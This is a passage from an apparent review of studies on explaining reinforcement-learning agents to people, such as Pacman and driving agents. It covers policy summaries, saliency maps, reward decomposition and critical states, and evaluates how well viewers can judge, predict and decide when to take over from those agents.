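Shortening the clips would reduce outcome bias, but it might also make people less accurate. A viewer who rarely plays the game may not recognize a bad move until a ghost catches Pacman. Shorter clips might also have hidden the capture that helped people reject the weakest player in Amir and Amir's second experiment. Researchers could measure how much people rely on outcomes by showing some participants the full clips and others the shortened ones.

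Amir and Amir's own remedy is to tell viewers how likely each situation is, while keeping the outcomes in the summary. A caption might say that the agent gets caught between two ghosts about once in ten games, so that viewers know not to treat one clip as typical. But some frequencies are almost scores. If a caption gives the number of ghosts eaten per game, people can again compare two numbers without watching the clips. A test with a hidden score would be safer if captions reported how often a situation arises but not how often the agent succeeds in it.

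### Score or survival

All of this assumes that the agent with the higher score is the better one. That is reasonable for the agents Amir and Amir tested, which learned from the same rewards and differed only in training time. The assumption is less clearly reasonable for agents with different goals. In *I Don't Think So*, Amitai and Amir note that there is often no clear ground truth, because one person may want a very cautious self-driving car while another would accept more risk to travel faster.

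The three agents in the 2023 study by Huber and colleagues show how much the choice of measure can matter. The first learned from the ordinary game score, in which blue ghosts (the ones Pacman can eat) are worth the most. The second received rewards only for power pills, the Atari study's name for power pellets. The third received a small reward for every step in which a ghost did not kill it.

| Agent | Average score | Average steps survived | Points per step |
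|---|---|---|---|
| Blue-ghost | 2,035.6 | 708.36 | 2.87 |
| Power-pill | 1,488 | 696.4 | 2.14 |
| Fear-ghosts | 944.4 | 6,490.16 | 0.15 |

The fear-ghosts agent has the lowest score but survives about nine times as long as either of the others. Its figure of 6,490 steps appears to be correct, although it is so much larger than the others that it could be a misprint for 649. Huber and colleagues left out the survival comparison between the blue-ghost and power-pill agents because their survival times were too close, but kept both comparisons with the fear-ghosts agent. If that agent had survived for 649 steps, all three would have been within 60 steps of each other.

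The data they collected to make the altered images also fit the larger figure. They sampled 400,000 states for each agent, then removed duplicates and balanced the number of examples per action. This left 230,450 states for the blue-ghost agent and 277,045 for the power-pill agent, but only 40,580 for the fear-ghosts agent. An agent that spends thousands of steps in the same few safe places would produce many duplicates.

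Huber and colleagues avoided an ambiguous question by asking participants to choose one agent to earn more points and one to survive longer. If they had asked only which agent participants wanted to play for them, someone who valued survival could have chosen the fear-ghosts agent for a good reason and still been wrong according to the score.

People can still choose the wrong agent when they are told the goal. Participants who saw the altered images were better at recognising what mattered most to each agent, averaging 1.65 out of 3 compared with 0.8 without them, but they were no better at choosing the right agent for points or survival. Huber and colleagues think that people also need to know which strategies work in the game. They observe that people often expect an agent that survives longer to score more, although an aggressive agent can score far more by eating blue ghosts.

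The people who called Amir and Amir's best agent risky may also have been wrong only about whether its risks paid off. Marking each answer just right or wrong can't distinguish that error from a misreading of how the agent behaves. Asking about points and survival separately, and then asking which strategy earns more, would better separate the two errors.

Even when score is the right measure, the average has to come from enough games. In *I Don't Think So*, the two weaker Frogger agents averaged 55,000 and 50,000 points over ten games each. A few lucky games could produce that 10% difference. In the 2020 study, Huber and colleagues calculated each average from the same 10,000 steps that supplied the clips. The advantage is that the clips and the ground truth describe the same games. But if a game lasted about 700 steps, as it did for two of the 2023 agents, each average came from only about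 14 games.

### When users already know the track record

One could object that hiding the score makes these experiments unrealistic. Someone buying a robot vacuum can read test results, and a company choosing between two trading agents can compare their past returns. If users have this information, what they can learn from clips alone may not matter much.

The objection is partly right. The average score is a better guide than five clips to which agent scores higher on average, and it is rational to use it. Baron and Hershey explain that one outcome cannot show whether a decision was good, but a series of outcomes from similar decisions can teach us the odds. They compare this to drawing cards from an unfamiliar deck to learn how many are red. So an agent selection task with a hidden score tests clips on a question for which a well-informed user would need them least.

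But researchers hide the score to test whether the clips carry information about the agent, and that test does not have to resemble a purchase. A track record also does not always help much. A new agent may not have one, and an existing record may come from conditions that differ from the user's own or may measure the wrong thing. For example, a buyer who wants an agent that survives would choose badly from the scores in the table above. An average also does not show when an agent is likely to fail, which someone needs to know before leaving it unsupervised.

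An experiment that hides the score supports the claim that people can learn something from clips, but it doesn't show whether clips would help someone who already has a good record of the agent's past performance. To test that, researchers would have to give every participant the record, show clips to only half of them, and ask questions that participants can't answer from the record alone.

### An experiment to measure the effect of hiding the score

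Researchers could measure how much difference hiding the score makes with a two-by-two design. Half of the participants would see the score and half would not. Within each half, some would watch HIGHLIGHTS clips and the others random clips. The results might look like this, with invented percentages of correct choices:

| | Random clips | HIGHLIGHTS clips | Gain from choosing the clips |
|---|---|---|---|
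| Score hidden | 60% | 75% | 15 points |
| Score shown | 88% | 90% | 2 points |

In this case, showing the score would have obscured most of the benefit of HIGHLIGHTS. If the gain were about 15 points in both rows, hiding the score would have made little difference to the comparison between the methods.

The benefit of HIGHLIGHTS shrinks from 15 points to 2 partly because there is less room for improvement above 88%. But it also shrinks when measured by odds ratio, from 2.0 with the score hidden to 1.2 with the score shown.

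The researchers would have to decide which score to show. An average over many games practically gives away the answer, while the running score in a clip can point to the wrong agent, as in the example with 200 dots, so people might do worse with a running score than with no score at all. It would be best to test the two kinds of score in separate groups, with each participant seeing only one condition, so that scores seen in one condition don't affect judgments in another.

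None of the four studies in the first table compared a visible score with a hidden one, perhaps because the comparison would take so many people. With the invented percentages above and one choice per person, researchers would need about 290 people in each of the four groups, or nearly 1,200 in total, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the two gains at the usual 5% significance level. To detect only the 15-point gain with the score hidden, they would need about 300 in total. Several choices per person would reduce both numbers. In 2020, Huber and colleagues ran a two-by-two experiment with 134 participants and three choices per person, but they varied the choice of clips and the use of saliency maps.

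## Asking what the agent is trying to do and what it will do next

People can pass an agent selection task while misunderstanding how the agents behave. A participant might choose the better Pacman player because she thinks it avoids ghosts, when it hunts them. The researchers would mark her choice as correct without learning of her mistake. In three studies published between 2019 and 2022, participants answered questions that can expose such mistakes: what matters to an agent, which of its goals comes first, or what it will do in a situation they have not seen.

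### Three Pacman agents with different rewards

Huber and colleagues wanted agents that differed in what they were trying to do, not only in how well they played. They trained three neural networks on the Atari version of Pacman, for 5 million steps each, and gave each one a different reward:

- The regular agent's reward was the ordinary game score.
- The power-pill agent got a reward only for eating power pills.
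- The fear-ghosts agent's reward was the ordinary score, with a penalty of 100 each time a ghost caught it. For the regular agent, the researchers had scaled the score so that a dot was worth 1. If they did the same here, one capture cost as much as 100 dots.

The fear-ghosts agent in their 2023 study had a different reward.

In the 2021 journal version, Huber and colleagues report 133 participants, one fewer than in the preprint. They were split into four groups of 33 or 34. One group watched random clips and another watched HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips. The other two groups watched the same clips with saliency maps, which marked in green what influenced the agent's choice. Everyone played the game and passed a quiz before the study began.

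Each summary had five clips, and each clip showed a chosen state along with the ten states before it and the ten after. A state covers four frames and the videos ran at 30 frames a second, so a clip lasted just under three seconds and a whole summary only about 14 seconds.

Because a random summary can be unusually good or bad by luck, Huber and colleagues made ten and assigned them to participants at random. But they seem to have made only one HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summary of each agent. If one of those contained a very revealing clip, everyone in both HIGHLIGHTS-DIV groups saw it.

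### The retrospection task and its scoring

Participants began with a retrospection task. For each agent, they watched the summary, briefly described the agent's strategy and chose up to three objects that they thought mattered most to it. The options were Pacman, normal pills (the dots), power pills, ghosts, blue ghosts and cherries (a 100-point bonus).

Two of the researchers who had trained the agents decided before the study how many points each object was worth:

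| Object | Power-pill agent | Regular agent | Fear-ghosts agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacman | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Normal pills | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Power pills | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Ghosts | −1 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Blue ghosts | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cherries | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Choosing Pacman always earned a point because all three agents relied on Pacman's position. Participants lost half a point for choosing an object that brought the agent some reward but that the agent did not focus on, and a full point for one that had nothing to do with the reward. Anyone who picked more than three objects scored zero for that agent.

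A participant who answered perfectly would score 2 + 2 + 3 = 7, and someone who picked three objects at random each time would average −0.25. But a participant who couldn't tell the agents apart could still earn 1 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 4 points, more than any group averaged, by picking Pacman, power pills and blue ghosts for all three. The score is therefore better for comparing groups than for judging how well any one group understood the agents.

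To score the written descriptions, the researchers had a coder who was not one of them sort the descriptions into 67 concepts, such as "avoiding ghosts", which they then merged into 16 groups. A description earned a point for each group that fitted the agent's strategy and lost one for each that contradicted it. Some true observations did not affect the score. For the fear-ghosts agent, "avoiding ghosts" earned a point, but "eating normal pills" was neutral because the agent did that only in passing.

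After the retrospection task, participants completed an agent selection task for all three pairs of agents. Huber and colleagues treat the choices as a measure of appropriate trust, meaning trust that matches what an agent can and cannot do. But a choice between two agents can only show relative trust, because someone may pick the better one and still trust both far too much.

### Checking that people watched

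Online participants can skip the videos and guess, so Huber and colleagues recorded what each person did with each video. They gave one point for a pause, one for reaching the end, and minus one for a video the participant never started. They did not force anyone to watch, because people who wanted to skip would have started the video and looked away.

They then left out anyone with fewer points than the task had videos. This removed five people from the retrospection task, which had three videos, and eleven from the agent selection task, which had six. They applied the rule to each task separately because some people watched properly at first and then stopped. The check is rough, since someone who paused one video many times could pass without watching all the others.

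### What the choice of clips changed

| Group | Correct choices between agents | Object score (maximum 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Random clips | 54% | 1.5 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips | 70% | 2.5 |
| Random clips with saliency maps | 65% | 0.73 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips with saliency maps | 71% | 2.55 |

Without saliency maps, people who watched HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips chose the better agent an average of 2.1 times out of three, compared with 1.63 for people who watched random clips (p = 0.014). The 95% confidence interval for random clips ran from 1.34 to 1.91, which includes the 1.5 expected from guessing, so people who watched them may have done no better than chance.

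These figures correspond to an odds ratio of about 2, compared with 5.15 in Amir and Amir's second experiment. The later result therefore confirms the direction of the earlier one but suggests a smaller benefit. The later study used different clips and tested neural networks instead of simpler agents, so it is hard to say why the results differ.

The retrospection task gave stronger evidence. People who watched HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips named what the agent was pursuing, such as power pills or blue ghosts, more often than people who watched random clips. One wrote, "Pacman wanted those ghosts!" The object score was 2.5 with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV and 1.5 with random clips (p = 0.008), and the gap was wider among people who also saw saliency maps (p = 0.00003).

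All these p-values appear to come from one-sided tests, which can detect a difference only in the predicted direction. Two-sided tests would roughly double them. Without saliency maps, the p-values would then be about 0.03 for the choices and 0.016 for the objects, still below the usual 0.05 threshold.

People who saw random clips with saliency maps chose the right agent 65% of the time, not far behind the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV groups, but they had by far the lowest object score. This score suggests that they had the poorest idea of what the agents were pursuing, even when they picked the right one. A researcher who had run only the agent selection task might have concluded that saliency maps can nearly make up for badly chosen clips.

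People who watched HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips without maps were also slightly more confident in the retrospection task and spent less time on it. Yet they gave more justifications that the coder classed as unsupported, 0.66 per person compared with 0.38 in the next-highest group. Huber and colleagues treat this as an isolated result because it did not recur in the agent selection task. It could also mean that a vivid clip gives people a strong impression they can't explain.

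### Why the saliency maps may have failed

Huber and colleagues made the maps with *layer-wise relevance propagation*, which works backwards through the neural network from the Q-value of the chosen action. It divides this value among the neurons that contributed to it, then divides each neuron's share among the neurons in the previous layer, and so on until every pixel has a share.

Suppose a neuron has a share of 10, and three neurons in the previous layer contributed to it in the proportions 6, 3 and 1. The standard rule passes 6, 3 and 1 back to them. In the layers that process the image, the researchers mostly used a rule that passes all 10 to the largest contributor. Their maps therefore mark a small area, usually around Pacman, whereas the standard rule marks nearly everything on the screen.

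The maps brought no significant improvement in either task. In the agent selection task, they raised the share of correct choices with random clips from 54% to 65% (p = 0.062) but made almost no difference with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips. Among people who watched HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, the written descriptions scored 2.13 with maps and 1.50 without (p = 0.088). This gain came mainly from people who noticed that the agent attended to the area around Pacman. An earlier study by Anderson and colleagues, which also asked people to describe an agent's strategy, found a similarly weak effect (p = 0.086).

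One likely reason for the poor result is that the saliency maps moved. Earlier studies had shown them as still images, which people could examine for as long as they liked. In this study, the green areas shifted during clips of less than three seconds. The researchers blended successive maps together to reduce flicker and let people pause the video, but one participant still complained that the green area was hard to see.

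People also found the maps hard to interpret. When an agent's attention was spread over the screen, it had not yet learned what was important, but some people in pilot studies thought such an agent was good because it seemed to be considering more information. A viewer who reasons like this will choose the worse agent even when the map is correct.

The maps also had a technical problem. To check whether they reflected what an agent had learned, Huber and colleagues replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, one layer at a time, starting from the output. The maps changed, but too little when only the last layers were random. Those layers turn what the network has detected on the screen into Q-values for particular actions. A map for going left may therefore look much like a map for going right, and a viewer can't tell from it why the agent chose one over the other.

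Many participants seem to have ignored the maps. Most explained their answers by describing what the agent did in the game, and few mentioned the green areas, especially when choosing between agents.

With about 33 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and it could also have missed some harm. With random clips, the object score was 0.73 with maps and 1.5 without. The researchers tested only whether maps improved the score and got p = 0.965, which implies a two-sided p of about 0.07 for the drop. Perhaps people took whatever was green to be the agent's goal, when in an uneventful clip it may just have been the nearest stretch of maze.

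### Splitting a Q-value into its parts

A saliency map marks where an agent's information came from. It does not show what the agent expected to gain. Reward decomposition does, by splitting each Q-value by kind of reward:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₙ(s, a).

Consider an agent that drives on a motorway and gets rewards for speeding up, for changing lanes and for being in the right-most lane. These Q-values are invented:

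| Action | Speeding up | Changing lanes | Right-most lane | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go faster | 30 | 12 | 4 | 46 |
| Move right | 18 | 16 | 9 | 43 |

The agent goes faster because the total reward for doing so is 46, only slightly more than the 43 for the alternative. The parts of each total show that the agent gives up some of the reward for its position on the road to gain more from speed.

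With reward decomposition, the agent has to learn to predict each part of its reward separately during training. It then adds up the predictions and takes the action with the highest total, so a chart of the parts shows the numbers the agent used to decide. A saliency map is calculated after training and may not match how the agent decides. However, reward decomposition works only if the reward divides into parts that mean something to the viewer, and it can't be added to an agent that has already learned from a single combined reward.

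### Ranking an agent's priorities

Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested these charts in two studies, one with a driving simulator called Highway and one with Atari Pacman. They trained four drivers with different rewards:

| Driver | Changing lanes | Speeding up | Right-most lane |
|---|---|---|---|
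| Good Citizen | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Fast and Furious | 5 | 8 | 1 |
| Dazed and Confused | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| Basic | 0 | 0 | 15 |

The three Pacman agents preferred normal pills, power pills and blue ghosts respectively.

In each study, the baseline group watched random clips of the agents in action, and another group watched HIGHLIGHTS clips (HIGHLIGHTS-DIV for Pacman). Two more groups saw only the middle state of each clip, as a still image with a chart. After the researchers removed people who failed an attention check or finished too quickly, 127 participants remained for Highway and 159 for Pacman.

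For pairs of rewards, such as speed and the right-most lane, participants said which one the agent prioritized or whether it was indifferent. With three options, random guessing would be right a third of the time. This task requires more than identifying an agent's main goal, because two agents with the same main goal may differ in what they would sacrifice for it.

In both studies, people who saw the charts ranked the priorities more accurately than people who watched either kind of clip, even though they saw only still images (p between 0.014 and 0.018 for Highway, p < 0.001 for Pacman). HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips helped more than random clips in Pacman (p = 0.002), but HIGHLIGHTS clips had no significant advantage in Highway. Septon and colleagues suggest this is because drivers on a motorway have too few ways to behave differently. Among people who saw charts, how the researchers had chosen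 the states made no significant difference overall.

Much of the charts' advantage may come from the question participants were asked. In Pacman, the size of a reward does not reveal an agent's priorities, because a maze has far more dots than ghosts. An agent with the standard rewards prioritized dots, even though each one was worth the least. The researchers determined the correct answers by watching each agent's actions and Q-values over several full games, and the charts showed participants the same kind of Q-values. A participant could find the answer by looking for the tallest bar, without thinking about how the agent plays, much as she could identify the better agent from a visible score. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that reward decomposition may have been "too suited" to their task.

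A similar caution applies to *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), in which 20 people answered questions about how several agents coordinated their tasks. They did better with a new kind of summary than with a separate graph for each agent, from which they had to work out the coordination themselves. In both cases, people did best when the explanation directly showed the information they needed to answer the question. Such an explanation is useful to someone who knows in advance what she will need to know, but her correct answers are weaker evidence of how well she understands the agent in general.

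### When two priorities are close

Septon and colleagues also looked at two comparisons in which the agent's preference was slight. The Fast and Furious driver got 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. The blue-ghost agent's Q-values for blue ghosts were only a little higher than those for normal pills. Few people identified these preferences:

| What participants saw | Speed before lane changes | Blue ghosts before normal pills |
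|---|---|---|
| Random clips | 18% | 12% |
| HIGHLIGHTS clips | 26% | 30% |
| Random images with charts | 44% | 20% |
| HIGHLIGHTS images with charts | 55% | 31% |

People who watched random clips scored below the 33% expected from guessing. For the blue-ghost agent, the 95% confidence interval was 0% to 23%, so the low score was probably not bad luck. The viewers seem to have formed a definite but wrong belief. The mistake is understandable because the agent eats the dots in its path on the way to a ghost, so most ordinary footage will show it eating dots.

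The paper gives no significance tests for these comparisons, which the researchers selected from a larger set. The results are a reason to test close priorities again, but only weak evidence that HIGHLIGHTS and charts work best together. The low scores still illustrate how questions about priorities can reveal misunderstandings that an agent selection task would miss. In a selection task, a participant could mistakenly believe that the blue-ghost agent prioritized eating dots, choose it for that reason, and still have picked the correct agent.

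### Choosing examples for a learner

A person who works alongside an agent needs to know what it will do next, including in situations that no summary showed her. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) directly tested whether people can predict an agent's actions in such situations. They picked the examples from which a learner could best reconstruct the policy, instead of using HIGHLIGHTS. Choosing examples this way requires an assumption about how the viewer learns.

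One possibility is *imitation learning*, in which the learner predicts that the agent will do what it did in similar situations. If the agent gave treatment A to two patients with high readings on a blood test, an imitation learner predicts treatment A for the next patient with a high reading, without inferring what the treatment is for. To choose examples for such a learner, the researchers' program repeatedly adds the example that leaves the fewest wrong predictions in the remaining states.

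The other possibility is *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which the learner first works out what rewards would explain the agent's behaviour. It then asks what an agent with those rewards would do in a new situation. Every action the agent takes rules out some rewards. Suppose an agent moves over coloured tiles, and going left will take it over three blue tiles and one red one, while going right will take it over one blue tile and two red ones. If it goes left, the rewards must satisfy

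3 × blue + 1 × red ≥ 1 × blue + 2 × red,

which simplifies to 2 × blue ≥ red. A red tile therefore can't be worth more than twice as much as a blue one. The program looks for the runs of behaviour that together rule out as many wrong rewards as possible. It can stop when all the rewards that remain would lead to the same policy.

An imitation learner benefits from examples spread over many kinds of situations, while a learner that infers rewards may gain more from a single detour that shows what the agent is avoiding.

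### Predicting actions in unseen states

Lage and colleagues recruited 147 people and gave each of them one summary of one agent. Some saw a 9-by-9 grid of coloured tiles, where each of the five colours had its own reward, from −100 to 100. Others saw an agent choose among four treatments for simulated HIV patients, each shown as a bar graph of six blood measurements. The researchers disguised the names of the disease and the drugs. They wanted tasks about which people had few expectations, so that participants would have to learn from the summary.

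The summaries were still displays, with arrows on the grid or treatments written above the graphs. After three practice questions, participants predicted the agent's action in nine states that the summary did not include, and then explained how they had decided. The researchers put the same nine questions to simulated learners of both kinds:

| Task | Summary made for | Simulated imitation learner | Simulated reward-inferring learner | People |
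|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV | imitation | 67% | 33% | 45% |
| HIV | inferring rewards | 33% | 78% | 33% |
| Grid | imitation | 78% | 22% | 38% |
| Grid | inferring rewards | 11% | 100% | 37% |

Guessing would be right 25% of the time on the HIV questions and 20% on the grid questions. The simulated learners did well only with summaries made for them, partly because the researchers chose summaries and test questions that showed this pattern.

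In the HIV task, 78% of participants described something like imitation, in which they looked for the patient whose graph most resembled the new one. Only one person described working out what a treatment was meant to achieve. As expected, people did better with the summary made for imitation (p < 0.001). With the other summary, they were right exactly as often as the simulated imitation learner.

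On the grid, people reasoned in more varied ways. About 27% described inferring a goal, such as reaching blue squares, and 15% described imitation. The other answers were too vague to classify. Accuracy differed significantly with how people reasoned, but not with which summary they saw. The 20 people who inferred a goal were right 66% of the time, compared with 27% for the 11 who imitated. Both groups were small, and more capable or careful participants may have been more likely both to find the goal and to describe it clearly, so the way people reasoned may not explain the whole gap.

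Lage and colleagues suggest that people may fall back on imitation when a subject is unfamiliar. That would fit both results, since anyone can imagine wanting to reach a blue square, but few people know what an HIV drug should do to six unnamed blood measurements. However, they did not vary familiarity separately, and the summaries for the two tasks also looked different.

People also paid attention to things the researchers had not intended. Some thought the agent on the grid was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions said that it responded only to colour. In the HIV task, some compared the overall shapes of the graphs. This may partly explain why people usually did worse than a well-matched simulated learner. But it may also have helped them when the summary was badly matched, since they scored 37% or 38% on the grid while mismatched simulated learners scored 11%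 or 22%.

The simulated learners let researchers measure how much a summary could have taught, which agent selection and retrospection do not. The grid summary made for inferring rewards contained enough information to answer all nine questions, but people who saw it got 37% right because they failed to extract that information. When people choose the wrong Pacman player, nobody knows whether five better clips existed or whether the viewers misread good ones.

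No group in the study saw random examples or a HIGHLIGHTS summary, so we can't tell from its results whether choosing examples for a learner helps people more than simpler methods do.

### When nobody knows how the viewer learns

If people extrapolate in different ways, a summary made for the wrong kind of learner can be nearly useless. In *Toward Robust Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) looked for summaries that would work for both kinds. In simulations of the HIV task and a small Pacman maze, some summaries made for one learner also served the other fairly well, but none did on the coloured grid. A designer who doesn't know how viewers will reason can therefore only sometimes choose a summary that works for both.

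Viewers can also be allowed to request particular demonstrations. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (2024) cites a 2022 study by Qian and Unhelkar that tested this. People performed best and gave the highest ratings when the program chose some of the demonstrations and they chose others.

Viewers' prior beliefs also matter. Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein (2025), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization*, object that methods based on state importance ignore these beliefs. A clip of Pacman running from a ghost teaches nothing to someone who already expects him to run, however large the gap between his actions' Q-values. Choudhury and colleagues propose estimating what the viewer believes about the agent's rewards and choosing demonstrations accordingly.

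Researchers can also ask about goals and actions in the same study. In *Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods* (2024), people taught an agent to move around a grid and then predicted both its goal and its actions. The two questions can reveal different errors. Someone may know that an agent is trying to reach the blue squares but mispredict its route. Someone else may predict every move in a familiar corner of the grid by repeating moves they have seen there, without knowing where the agent is trying to go.

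## Judging where an agent will fail and when to take over

Someone who supervises an agent needs to know, ideally in advance, where it is likely to fail. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026), an article on robots that work close to people, notes that drivers of partly automated cars mostly discover the car's limits by watching it fail on their first few drives. The article proposes structured first sessions in which people see a robot's limits before using it unsupervised.

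A video summary that shows the right moments could help people judge where an agent will fail and when to take over. Two studies, published in 2018 and 2020, tested whether people can learn an agent's limits from a few selected moments.

### Critical states

In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) call a state *critical* if most actions lead to a much worse result than the best one. For example, a self-driving car is in a critical state when the car in front brakes hard and it must slow down at once, but not on an empty motorway, where speeding up a little hardly matters. This is similar to the state importance that HIGHLIGHTS uses, but Huang and colleagues mostly worked with individual states instead of clips. They define critical states in two ways.

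The entropy-based definition uses the probabilities with which a policy picks its actions. Entropy measures how evenly these probabilities are spread:

H(s) = −Σₐ π(a|s) ln π(a|s),

where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. The state is critical if H(s) is below a threshold t. If a policy picks each of four actions 25% of the time, the entropy is 1.39. If it picks one action 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, the entropy is 0.17. With a threshold of 0.5, only the second state is critical.

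This works only if the policy acts randomly when its choice doesn't matter. Many trained agents always take the same action in a given state, so their entropy is zero and every state looks critical. Huang and colleagues therefore used *maximum-entropy reinforcement learning*, which adds a small bonus for acting randomly. The agent learns to act randomly where this barely reduces its other rewards and to act more consistently elsewhere.

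The value-based definition compares the best action with the average of all actions. A state is critical if

maxₐ Q(s, a) − averageₐ Q(s, a) > t.

At the Pacman crossroads with one ghost, the Q-values were 400, 395, 390 and 60. Their average is about 311, so the gap between the highest value and the average is 89. In the position with two ghosts, the Q-values were 450, 450, 60 and 50, and the gap is 198.

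Huang and colleagues found the value-based definition more reliable in practice. A policy can sometimes collect the bonus for randomness through a quirk of the simulator. For example, if the simulator caps steering commands, the policy can vary its commands above the cap without changing how the car moves. Its entropy is then high even where steering matters.

A supervisor who has seen an agent's critical states could refuse to use it if it does something wrong in one of them or treats a harmless situation as critical. If she does use it, she could take over in situations that she considers critical but the agent apparently does not. For example, a car's critical states might include red lights and pedestrians at a crosswalk. If none of them shows someone crossing elsewhere, the passenger should be ready to brake when she sees someone doing so.

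This requires a lot of her. She has to know the task well, remember what she saw and notice what was missing.

### Pong with one planted error

In their first study, Huang and colleagues tested how people respond to errors in a set of critical states. They used Pong, a game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. They put the sets together by hand, so that each contained at most one error, and recruited 72 people through Mechanical Turk, an average of 12 for each of six groups:

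- One group saw a correct set, with the right move in each critical state.
- One saw a set with a wrong move in a critical state.
- One saw a set from which a critical state was missing.
- Two saw a set with an extra state that was not critical, or only weakly so.
- The last group saw no states. The researchers told them only that the policy "wins in 95% of cases".

Before learning about the policy, participants looked at six positions in the game and said whether a particular move was critical in each. They agreed that only two were critical, both with the ball close to the agent's paddle. After learning about the policy, they rated how much they trusted it, whether they would deploy it and whether it needed their help. They then went through the six positions again and said whether they would take control.

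People who had seen the wrong move trusted the policy less, judging it significantly worse on all three ratings than people who had seen the correct set (p < 0.0001). A missing or extra critical state made no significant difference to the ratings. Huang and colleagues suggest that people gave the policy the benefit of the doubt because Pong is so simple.

A missing state is also harder to notice than a wrong move. People in that group saw one state in which the agent did the right thing. To find the problem, they had to think of another critical state and infer from its absence that the agent might not know how to handle it. This is a serious weakness in a safety check, because a supervisor most needs to take over when the agent has not recognised a danger.

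The answers about taking control were less clear. Almost half of the people who saw the correct set would still have taken control in a critical position, although they had seen the agent do the right thing in a similar one. As a group, people who saw the correct set tended to take control less often than people who knew only the 95% figure. People who had seen the wrong move took control more often than those who had seen the correct set. This difference was significant in one of the two critical positions (p = 0.05) and in a weakly critical position (p < 0.01).

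People who saw a set with a missing or extra state also tended to take control more often in the critical positions (p = 0.11). So asking about specific positions may have revealed a suspicion that the general ratings did not show, but the groups were too small to be sure.

### Two drivers that crash almost equally often

For their main study, Huang and colleagues trained two neural networks to steer a car past slower traffic on a simulated motorway. Policy A trained for 10,000 iterations and policy B for 3,000. A crashed once every 700 time-steps on average and B once every 640, so their crash rates hardly differed. Many crashes were unavoidable because the car could steer but not brake, and every other car was slower. But B failed in a few simple traffic situations that A had learned to handle.

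To find critical states, the researchers recorded 10,000 time-steps of each policy's driving and kept the most critical 10%. To avoid showing ten versions of the same near-collision, they sorted these states into ten groups by similarity and took the most critical state from each.

Sixty people took part, in three groups of 20. One group saw what each policy did in its ten critical states, another saw what it did in random states, and the third watched one minute of continuous driving. Everyone rated both policies, first on how much they trusted each one and then on how likely they would be to take control in each of nine traffic situations, seven of them critical.

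People who saw the critical states tended to rate policy A higher on every question, while people who saw random states rated the two policies about the same. The results for trust were not significant, and the test of whether A's advantage depended on which states people saw gave p = 0.1. The only significant difference in ratings was on a question asked only of the critical-states group, which was whether they agreed with the policy's choice of critical states (p = 0.01).

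Answers to the question about taking control distinguished the policies better. Across the seven critical situations, people who had seen critical states were more likely to take control from B than from A (p = 0.001). The other two groups showed no significant difference between A and B.

This is the strongest evidence in the paper that critical states help, but it has three weaknesses. First, 60 people each answered questions about two policies in seven situations, giving 840 answers. The analysis seems to have adjusted for some people being more willing to take control in general, but otherwise treated the answers as nearly independent. One person's seven answers about the same policy are substantially correlated, so the p-values are probably too low.

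The analysis also combined the seven situations, so someone who took over twice counted the same whether B failed in those two situations or handled them well. B failed in at least two of the seven, and the paper doesn't report whether people took over more often in those two. The result therefore shows that people were warier of the worse driver, but not that they knew where it would fail.

The third weakness is that seeing critical states probably led people to trust B too much. Those who had seen them were less likely than people in the other groups to take control from either policy. This may have been an improvement for A, but B still failed in situations that people now felt happier to leave to it.

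### What a decision to take over measures

A trust rating leaves the participant to decide what "trust" refers to. She may trust the car on an empty road but not in traffic, and a single number can't show this. A question about taking control refers to a specific situation, so researchers can compare the answer with what the agent would have done there. The question is also closer to the decision a supervisor has to make.

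*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) provides separate evidence that taking over reflects trust, since people became less likely to intervene as their trust in a robot grew. But more trust is not always better. In the study's simulations, a robot that might fail with a glass cup did better if it had lowered the person's trust by failing earlier, because the person was then likely to step in before the robot handled the cup.

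But the decision also depends on the downside of taking over and how well the person would do the task herself. Suppose a failure costs $100, taking over costs $2 and she would never fail. She should then take over whenever the chance of failure is above 2%, even if the agent succeeds 95% of the time. If taking over has no downside, she should do it whenever she thinks she would do better than the agent. This may be why so many people took control in Pong, since they did not have to play the game and nothing happened if they stepped in needlessly.

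In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) had people bet money on a similar judgement. They showed 326 participants videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic bottle in the trash. Before each video, participants bet $2 on either the robot or a coin toss. Someone who wants to keep her money should bet on the robot only if she thinks it will succeed more than half the time. The researchers combined each bet with the participant's confidence in it to give a score from −5 (very confident in the coin) to 5 (very confident in the robot).

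People lost most confidence when the robot failed in an obviously clumsy way:

| What the robot did | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle instead of picking it up | −3.40 |
| Froze before picking it up | −2.46 |
| Put a marker pen in a mug | −1.68 |
| Put a stapler in the trash | −0.67 |
| Put a reusable thermos in the trash | +0.19 |

The evidence for a difference between the failures is weak (p = 0.068 after correction for multiple tests). But 42% of participants who saw the thermos video thought the robot had succeeded. Including failures in a summary helps little if viewers don't recognise them. A supervisor can easily spot a wrong move in Pong but may not notice when an agent smoothly carries out the wrong task.

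Violette and colleagues found no significant difference in viewers' confidence between a video in which the robot failed and then succeeded and a video that showed only a success. So a clip that continues until it shows the agent recovering may leave viewers as confident as if the agent had made no mistake.

### Failures outside the critical states

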